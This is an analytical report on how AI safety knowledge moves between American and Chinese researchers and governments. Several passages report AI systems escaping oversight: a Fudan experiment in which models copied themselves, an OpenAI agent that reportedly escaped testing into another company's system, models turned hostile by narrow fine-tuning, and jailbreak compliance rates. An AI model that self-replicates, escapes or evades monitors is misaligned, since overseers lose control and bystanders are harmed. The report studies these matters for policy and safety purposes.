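These two recommendations conflict to some extent. People who discuss only reporting rules may never build the trust that Ding considers necessary for complex technology. This is why Hecker wanted to begin with open scientific research. AI researchers could similarly study open-weight models together, since anyone can already download these. They would learn how the other side works without revealing anything about their own most advanced systems. Like work on civilian nuclear material, this research could be technically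 difficult without being especially secret.

The fusion experiment is harder to copy. The British physicists measured the machine that had produced the disputed result. Foreign researchers can query a model that an AI company has released, but they can't tell whether it behaves like the models the company uses internally. For them to do what the physicists did, the company would have to let them run their own tests on an internal model.

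AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. Some people Hecker met in 1994 were still involved ten years later, and the weapons they wanted to make safer still existed. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and researchers often change employers. Trust between individuals may survive a change of job, but detailed knowledge of a particular model soon becomes less useful. Reviews every few years, like those at nuclear plants, would miss entire generations of models.

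The greatest difference is who owns the technology. In the nuclear cases, governments controlled the weapons and employed or funded the scientists. A letter from the State Department was enough to authorise the American laboratories to work with China. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would not by itself give either side access to an AI company's safety methods. But companies can publish many of these methods without waiting for a treaty, if export controls allow it.

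Companies also have more rivals than governments did. If five American and five Chinese companies wanted to share a sensitive method, they would form 25 cross-border pairs and 20 domestic ones. Many of these companies compete for the same customers, so an American company might be as reluctant to help another American company as to help a Chinese one. Nuclear reactor operators have shown that companies can review one another's safety without their governments being close allies, but they did not have to worry that a visiting reviewer would use what they learned to build a better product.

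## What has crossed between American and Chinese AI safety research

American and Chinese researchers can usually read each other's papers and download each other's open models without asking permission. Far more safety knowledge has therefore crossed through papers and code than through any agreement between the two governments. There is good evidence that concepts and methods have crossed, but weaker evidence that norms have, because a company can publish safety rules without following them when it decides whether to release a model.

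### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The idea's early history is mostly British and American. It goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines.

Chinese policy already had similar-sounding language. A 2017 government plan called for AI to be *kekong*, or "controllable", and ethical norms from 2021 required it to stay under human control at all times. But *kekong* also appears in a stock phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and the 2021 norms were mainly about people's right to refuse an AI service or switch it off. Neither sense involves a system that resists being switched off. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping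 told Donald Trump in November 2026 that AI must always remain "under human control", but the phrase alone isn't evidence that the idea came from abroad.

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is better. In October 2023 three Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in a paper warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. Xue chaired a committee that advised the Chinese government on AI governance. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework. It described a future system that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second edition, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

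This description is much more specific than "controllable" and close to what safety researchers elsewhere had been writing. The drafters evidently reworked the concept, adding the possibility of AI becoming self-aware, which most Western safety researchers don't consider necessary for the danger. It is unclear how the concept reached them, but China had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, Chinese scientists had attended international meetings, and anyone could read the papers.

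Researchers at Fudan University tested part of the concept in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Llama succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Qwen in 90 percent. The researchers' conclusion that the models had crossed a red line was too strong, because the models followed an instruction and already had access to their own files. A system that escaped would also have to obtain another computer, pay for it and avoid detection.

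The concept of loss of control has also entered diplomacy. Before the American and Chinese governments' planned talks in November 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, asked in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* which model behaviours should count as serious loss of control. So Chinese officials and researchers use the concept in their own work, but there is less evidence that it has changed what developers must do. China's 2024 standard for generative AI, for example, does not include loss of control among its 31 risks.

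### A training method that went both ways

Training from human feedback became the standard way to make language models helpful and less harmful after OpenAI and Anthropic published their versions in early 2022. In October 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University published a variant called Safe RLHF.

The usual single score for each answer can hide a conflict, since clear instructions for a crime are helpful to the person who asked. The Peking University team had people judge helpfulness and harm separately and trained a model to predict each judgment. One predicts a reward, *R*, and the other a cost, *C*, which is above zero when an answer is harmful. Training then aims for:

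highest average *R*, provided that average *C* ≤ 0

The procedure rewards each answer with *R* − *λC*. The weight *λ* rises while the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls once they are safe enough. Suppose a harmful answer has *R* = 3 and *C* = 1, and a safer one has *R* = 2 and *C* = −1. With *λ* = 0.2, the harmful answer scores 2.8 and the safer one 2.2. With *λ* = 1, the harmful answer scores 2 and the safer one 3. The ranking changes at *λ* = 0.5. Developers don't have to guess the right weight in advance because training adjusts it.

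The team started from its own copy of Alpaca, a Stanford model built on Meta's LLaMA. After three rounds of training, harmful answers on the team's own test fell from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent. Many questions in the team's related dataset, BeaverTails, came from Anthropic's public collection of attacks on a language model. This is clear evidence that the team used American research, since it took an American model, data and procedure and changed one step.

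The general method of training models on people's preferences has gone further and changed regular practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek describe it as a normal stage in building their models, and they cite the American papers. Commercial interest surely helped, because this training also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. A safety method that only slowed a product down would probably have spread less easily.

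Chinese work has also reached American researchers. In June 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and its partners released WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful requests and answers. They tested it on two of the Peking University team's datasets, the first of which had been published less than a year earlier.

A DeepSeek training method from February 2024 spread even more widely. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.5, so training reinforces the right answers and discourages the wrong ones. The method saves computing power because it doesn't need a separate model to estimate how well an answer should score. American researchers soon adopted it, but mostly to improve reasoning. Its adoption shows that Chinese methods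 can become routine in the United States, but it is little evidence about whether safety methods do.

### Safety frameworks

The norm of developers publishing safety frameworks began with Anthropic in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits. By March 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

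In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for dangers but, unlike the Seoul signatories, did not promise to stop at a set limit.

The closest Chinese counterpart came in July 2025 from Concordia AI and the state-backed developer Shanghai AI Laboratory. China Focus describes Concordia as a Beijing-registered social enterprise whose founder, Brian Tse, was once affiliated with an Oxford centre for AI governance. Concordia has also written reports with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It is a good example of a broker, and the norm probably reached Shanghai partly through it.

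The framework sorts a model's risks into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

American frameworks work in much the same way, but the Shanghai framework is not a copy of any of them. For example, it includes large-scale persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the main categories in its framework three months earlier.

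The laboratory also applied its framework to recent models, including American ones, in a technical report published the same month. It found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For most models, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone on biological and chemical dangers.

The norm reaches the third grade because the laboratory used it in its own work. To show a change in regular practice, the laboratory would have to point to a model that it delayed, or released under tighter limits, because of a yellow result. The technical report contains test results but no release decisions. This is also only one laboratory, and China's largest AI companies face more commercial pressure to release models quickly.

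### What open-weight models let outsiders study

Foreign researchers can repeat an attack on an open-weight model thousands of times, retrain the model or examine its internal workings, and the developer can't refuse them access. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used this access to test DeepSeek's models. When testers applied a common technique for getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center was not a neutral judge, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. But anyone, including DeepSeek, can download the same model and check the result.

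Chinese models have also helped Western researchers understand American ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They showed this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a Qwen model. Outsiders can't access GPT-4o's weights, so later researchers used Qwen models to look for the internal changes behind the behaviour.

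An open model can be useful in an emergency too. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and got into a system belonging to Hugging Face. A Chinese open model from Z.ai helped to contain it. No one had to arrange this help between governments, or even with Z.ai.

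American researchers can study leading Chinese models more closely than Chinese researchers can study leading American ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. There are exceptions, such as the open models OpenAI released in August 2025.

Even a complete set of parameters leaves out much of what a safety researcher wants to know, such as the training data, the filters around the company's own service and staff's reasons for deciding that a model was safe to release. Access to the parameters could also end. According to Xiao, American officials have considered additional security reviews of Chinese open-weight systems, and Chinese companies could stop releasing their best models for commercial reasons alone.

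### Meetings and joint reports

Scientists and policy experts have met throughout the worst periods of recent relations. Their main channels have left these results:

| Channel | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, twelve rounds since October 2019 | The glossary of AI terms, published in 2024 and updated in January 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, five meetings since October 2023 | Joint statements, including five "red lines" from Beijing in March 2024 |
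| International AI Safety Report | A shared assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts |
| China AI Development and Safety Research Network, launched in February 2025 | A Chinese contact point for foreign safety institutes |
| Singapore conference, April 2025 | The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries |
| Fudan workshop, March 10, 2026 | A comparison of how countries regulate the most advanced AI |

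The red lines are the most specific of these products. Participants from both countries agreed that AI systems should not, for example, copy themselves without human approval or help develop weapons of mass destruction. The Fudan experiment and the Shanghai framework both used the phrase "red lines" within the next sixteen months. The phrase is common in Chinese politics, so it may not have come from the statement.

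The evidence is more direct for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Xiao proposes an agenda for the two governments based on the report's three categories of risk, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report makes no exception for governments in the first category, but Xiao narrows it to misuse by non-state actors. This makes the list easier for two rival governments to discuss, but it omits what states might do with AI, which is one of the dangers each fears most from the other.

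The Singapore Consensus shows that researchers from rival countries could agree on what to study, but not that any of them changed their research because of it. Many signatories already worked on the problems it lists and might have continued that work without it.

The Chinese research network includes Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two agencies with direct government ties. This gives it influence in Beijing, but as China Focus points out, Western partners may wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal judgment or an official position. The network is also a loose coalition, so a foreign institute that reaches an agreement with it can't assume that every member will abide by it.

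American participants have the opposite problem. Private foundations pay for most of their dialogues, which is why the talks survived changes of president, but other think tanks advise Congress on competition with China. For instance, no channel connects the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary to the US standards agency's work. China Focus suggests giving the dialogues official contacts at both countries' standards bodies. This would cost little and make any influence easier to trace.

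### The government channel in 2026

The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. In September the two countries' chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

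Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Afterwards, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the full Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
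| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Researchers normally use it for systems far beyond human ability, so a literal reader of the American text could think the channel excludes the failures of today's models. As with *anquan*, the two sides can agree to the same sentence and expect different things from it.

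Neither text states who operates the channel, which incidents a government must report or how quickly the other must answer. Yuyuan Tantian pointed out the same gaps in October, warned against leaving the mechanism as a verbal promise and asked what would happen to a side that failed to report. According to the commentary, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that there had been little time in September and that the governments planned to take up specific problems in November.

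On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they did, officials would for the first time be discussing safety methods as well as the need for them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He also described a narrower promise, that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military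 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The difference between "any" and "major" could determine whether a drone may choose its own target. The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

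It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. On November 24, the caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the round as scheduled for that month. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as that round. By early December, there was no public report of a separate expert meeting or of the two sides exchanging testing methods.

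### Export controls and other barriers

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft would not restrict foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

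American export rules also exempt published information. Both countries' laws therefore restrict a published paper much less than the help someone needs to use it, and tacit knowledge passes through that kind of help. A Chinese laboratory could publish a method for monitoring agents and release the code. But if its engineers then spent a month helping an American company adapt the method, they might have to share unpublished details of a listed technology, and would probably need a licence.

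Peer review is a borderline case because reviewers read papers before publication. In May 2019, after the United States restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, the IEEE, a large engineering association based in New York, barred Huawei employees from reviewing for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In both this case and the NeurIPS dispute of 2026, a scientific organisation first applied sanctions more broadly than it had to, because its lawyers had more to fear from a violation than from turning researchers away.

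The United States and China renewed their general science agreement in December 2024. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* presents the agreement's new rules on reciprocity, data security and settling disputes as a possible model. But the US State Department said the agreement would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, so joint work on AI safety may well fall outside it.

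Many barriers are not written into law. A US House committee has treated papers written with Chinese colleagues as a security threat since 2024, and the Quincy Institute reports that some Chinese research groups now avoid American partners by choice. Xiao wants meetings online or in third countries, where researchers could disagree openly without worrying that taking part would make later travel harder. When people stay away for this reason, there is no refused permit to count, so it is hard to know how much exchange such fears prevent.

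Computing power is another limit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions targeted Chinese AI development in general, but they may also slow safety research, because safety researchers need such chips to retrain large models or examine their internal workings.

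Security warnings can stop even ordinary use of another country's AI models. According to Xiao, Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the model. Whether or not the warning was justified, the ban left fewer Chinese engineers with first-hand experience of an American company's safeguards.

### Whether talking changes anything

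Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, gives the main Chinese argument for cooperation, which is that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack. If an American company's agent escaped and disrupted a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders might have only hours to decide whether the United States did it on purpose, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation.

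A call would help only if China had reason to believe it, since a real attacker would also describe the damage as an accident. The caller would need to supply evidence that Chinese experts could check, such as records of the agent's actions, and experts on both sides would need to know beforehand what such records look like. This is a good argument for technical contact before a crisis, which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, also favour from the American side.

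Other arguments appeal to self-interest. The Quincy Institute says that China now leads in many areas of science, so Americans who cut ties lose track of important research. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, the Chinese commentator Zhang Rui (2026) proposes keeping strict limits on military AI and advanced chips while opening up safety research and testing standards. Compatible tests would also save money for companies that otherwise have to test the same model differently for each market. Deciding which subjects to open up is harder, because some safety methods also make models more capable.

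Sceptics reply that both governments can endorse human control of AI without giving anything up. In the same month that Bessent promised to exchange testing practices, the United States tightened its chip restrictions and Trump repeated his objections to regulation. In China, even Xiao, who supports the talks and whose Tsinghua centre runs the dialogue with Brookings, complains that Beijing has yet to publish a clear agenda for them.

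The record of crisis lines also supports the sceptics. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to speak to him even though the line worked. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way, most likely in the kind of confrontation the governments created it for.

The evidence from an agreement on hacking is more mixed. In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye later found far fewer Chinese intrusions into the networks it watched, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. The agreement may have reinforced a change that China was already making for other reasons, such as American indictments and a reorganisation of its military. In 2018, American officials accused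 China of breaking its promise.

The sceptics have a strong case against official talks, which have so far produced no known change in how either country builds or tests AI. Their case against contact between researchers is much weaker, because Chinese scientists have used an American training method and the idea of a safety framework, and American scientists have used Chinese data and models, without waiting for their governments. These exchanges also suggest that official talks aren't necessary for every kind of sharing. The talks matter most for information that can't be downloaded, such as a prompt and credible warning about an accident.

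The governments could answer some of these doubts by practising with the incident channel and naming the people who run it. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, send each other test messages every hour, so both sides would quickly notice a fault. By early December, neither the American nor the Chinese government had announced a test of the AI channel.

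## When sharing safety knowledge raises the danger

If American and Chinese officials do exchange testing methods, they may prevent accidents. They may also teach each other how to build stronger models, or where the other side's defences are weak. Much safety knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it helps prevent harm but can also help cause it or strengthen a rival. Sharing it can backfire in three ways:

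- The knowledge improves the receiver's AI systems. Training from human feedback made language models less harmful, but it also made them much more useful.
- It exposes weaknesses in the sender's systems. A company that explains how its monitor catches a deceptive model also gives clues about what the monitor would miss.
- It leads the receiver to take more risks, a response known as risk compensation. A company with a better filter may release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

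Keeping technical details secret can limit the first two problems, but it does much less to limit risk compensation, which can happen even when a safety method works as intended and no enemy learns from it.

### Which research rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers of working with a rival state on AI safety. The work could:

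1. advance the most capable AI systems in the world
2. help the rival more than it helps the other side
3. reveal secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure
4. give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

Bucknall and colleagues then apply this list to four areas of research. They consider verification and protocols less challenging for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations:

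| Area | Why sharing can be fairly safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing power | It mostly confirms what someone has already claimed | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a backdoor lets a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | They record what both sides already know | States promote standards that favour their own companies |
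| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | General testing software reveals few secrets | The same tools can help build stronger or harmful systems |
| Evaluations: tests of abilities and safety | Tests measure a model without improving it | Testing techniques can improve a model, and weapons tests can reveal secrets |

Cooperating on verification is relatively safe because the two sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm how much computing power a company used for training without seeing the model. To make hidden backdoors harder to plant, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

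Evaluations are harder to share safely because testers try to bring out everything a model can do. Telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A test for dangerous abilities also gives anyone who wants those abilities a score to aim for. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk, and so does basic research on what makes a test reliable.

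The differences within each area are therefore large, so a government would do better to apply the four questions to a specific project than to rely on the ranking. The ranking is also based on the researchers' judgment rather than on a comparison of past projects. They did not try to estimate the benefits of each area, so a risky project could still be worth more than a safe one. Their list omits risk compensation, although they don't claim that it is complete.

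American and Chinese researchers already take some of these risks. Among the safety papers Bucknall and colleagues counted, China has been the most common foreign partner of American authors since 2017, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

Developments since the paper appeared in April 2025 have mostly supported its caution about evaluations. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment to keep useful information from other developers. Bucknall and colleagues also thought that evaluations were unlikely to advance AI capabilities directly, but tests of unreleased models in 2026 produced dangerous new knowledge of how to attack widely used cryptography.

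### How a safer system can cause as many accidents

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for ten customers, and each deployment has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident within a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 18.3 percent

A rival then shares a method that halves the chance of an accident in each deployment. The overall result depends on how many customers the company now decides to serve:

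| Accident chance per deployment | Deployments | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 18.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1% | 20 | 18.2% |
| 1% | 30 | 26.0% |

Doubling the number of deployments cancels almost all of the gain, and tripling it leaves the public in more danger than before. This isn't necessarily bad, since with 20 deployments, twice as many customers benefit from the agent at about the same total risk. The outcome is worse for bystanders, who may share the risk without benefiting.

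Real accidents may not be independent. If every copy of the agent has the same flaw, many could fail at once. The chance of at least one accident would then rise more slowly with the number of deployments, but an accident could be much larger.

A company could also respond by cutting its own safety work. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and uses "risk compensation" only when a company chooses a more capable or more dangerous system. In the example, crowding out might raise the chance of an accident back to 2 percent while the number of customers stayed at ten. The total risk would be almost the same as with 20 safer deployments, but no additional customers would benefit.

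### When better safety makes a race more dangerous

Competition gives people a stronger reason to respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be the first to use a powerful new technology. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a less powerful version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Waiting may help, because a state can eventually learn enough to deploy the technology without any risk of disaster.

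The model assumes both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. How much they mind losing depends on the enmity between them. When enmity is 0, a state doesn't care who wins, and when it is close to 1, the state considers a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, one state starts slightly ahead and enmity is 0.3. The last column here follows from the paper's equations and settings:

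| Chance of disaster from deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait; if the weaker state catches up, both deploy a less powerful version | 4% |
| 16% | Always deploy their most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Always deploy their most powerful version | 6% |

Reducing the danger of each deployment from 22 to 16 percent makes the race about four times as dangerous, because both states then stop waiting. Once they are taking the greatest risk available, further improvements can't make them more reckless, so the total danger falls.

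These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour that is still in each one's interest. If they were already deploying their most powerful versions at 22 percent, perhaps because neither trusted the other to wait, the improvement to 16 percent would simply have made them safer.

Using the model, Stafford and colleagues found that a safety improvement is more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals tend to be reckless already. Risk compensation is therefore a better argument against careless sharing between cautious competitors than against sharing with an enemy. But a government has the most to fear from strengthening a bitter rival or exposing its own weaknesses to one.

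Shared knowledge can also help the weaker state catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this increases the danger if enmity is moderate or the weaker state is too far behind to have much chance of winning. Such a state would otherwise have stayed out of the race. If enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, catching up makes the race safer, because that state no longer has to gamble on a technology it barely understands.

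Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model of competing companies, which Trager and Dafoe also helped develop. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough even if everyone adopts it. The breakthrough increases danger overall only if it improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

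The sudden jump from 4 to 17 percent in the race between states is probably due partly to the small number of choices the states have. A government that could adjust its plans gradually might offset only part of the safety gain. In both models, better safety is most likely to help when companies or states already operate so close to their technical limits that they have little room to take more risk. Seat belts and bicycle helmets are a reason for optimism, since Modeling Cooperation notes that people usually offset only part of the protection these devices provide.

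Sharing can even prevent a race if the receiver promises restraint in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of weapons work. If the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only when the gap between the competitors is neither too wide nor too narrow.

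### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

A rival can learn from the results of a safety test how capable a model is, as well as how safe it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such information affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

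A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than skipping precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
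| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Of the three cases, the safest is when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if that capability is low, to make up for it. When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close those capabilities are, because the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 gives 0.2, or an 80 percent chance of disaster.

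The second team could win by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so the leader lowers its own safety just far enough that the second team would not gain by doing this. Publishing every team's capability is therefore most dangerous when it reveals that the top two teams are almost level.

Companies can't choose complete ignorance now, since they sell their models and anyone can test them, so the practical choice is between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer when skill matters little and enmity is low, but private information is safer when skill matters a lot.

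*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is more favourable to openness. In its model of competing states, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead brings a much larger chance of winning. The results may differ partly because the best score always wins in the 2013 model, so even a tiny lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that a state that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability and too little on safety. Accurate information would correct this mistake.

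However, correcting a mistaken belief about a rival's progress doesn't always end a race. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

All these models treat information about capability separately from knowledge of how to prevent accidents, but a real exchange usually contains both. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries can build trust and reduce enmity. In their model, less enmity either lowers the danger or leaves it unchanged. If this effect were strong enough, it could outweigh the harm from revealing that the race is close.

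### Evidence of how companies respond

The models can't reveal whether AI companies actually take more risks after receiving a safety method, because the answer depends on numbers that the modellers had to assume. Finding out would require records of how companies used the method:

- how many systems they deployed, and what those systems were allowed to do
- how many accidents happened in total, as well as per deployment
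- how much the companies spent on their own safety work
- whether managers gave the new method as a reason for releasing a model

Comparing a company's risk before and after it adopts the new method would be misleading, because AI use is growing anyway. Suppose a company with the method goes from 10 deployments to 20, while similar companies without it go from 10 to 18. Most of the growth would have happened without the method. At the earlier accident rate of 2 percent, 18 deployments would have a 30.5 percent chance of at least one accident, compared with 18.2 percent for 20 deployments with the method. The method would have reduced the danger considerably, even though the company's risk hardly changed from the year before.

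The best test would be to introduce a safeguard first in randomly chosen product teams at one company, and see whether they launched more products or gave their agents more freedom than the teams still without it. This would be practical inside a single company, but rival governments are unlikely to agree to anything similar.

Safety frameworks also make some risk compensation official policy. Under the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, for example, a developer can continue if a safeguard moves its model from the red zone to the yellow zone. This is reasonable if the limits are strict and the safeguard works. But a framework that applies its limits to each model separately could allow many releases that are individually acceptable but together carry a substantial risk.

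### The dispute over cryptographic discoveries

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not immediately threaten the public. They had reported the discoveries to the US government and restricted access to them. They did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

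The companies could share the warning without the method because people can protect themselves without knowing how an attack works. They can do so by switching to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

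Even a bare warning helps attackers a little, because they learn there is something to find. Soviet engineers similarly learned from the 1962 speech on coded locks that such locks were practical. The dates could also help attackers, since one who knew that a model had found a weakness in a few days might search harder than one who thought it had taken months.

Anthropic was more open about its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography, which it published on November 30. It had first shared them privately, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explained in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that the new attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems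 now in use. Publishing the research therefore let other experts check the mathematics at little immediate risk. The withheld discoveries concern cryptography that people still rely on, so a mistake in disclosing them could do much more harm.

Reports differ on whether the government also tried to slow the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause the research, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' findings and use them to make progress on breaking encryption.

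The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026), the NSA said on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The article also cites earlier Reuters reports that the companies had paused their cryptography research under pressure from the NSA. Reuters also reported that the agency was considering new rules that could require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do with AI in this area and give the NSA a first look at significant findings.

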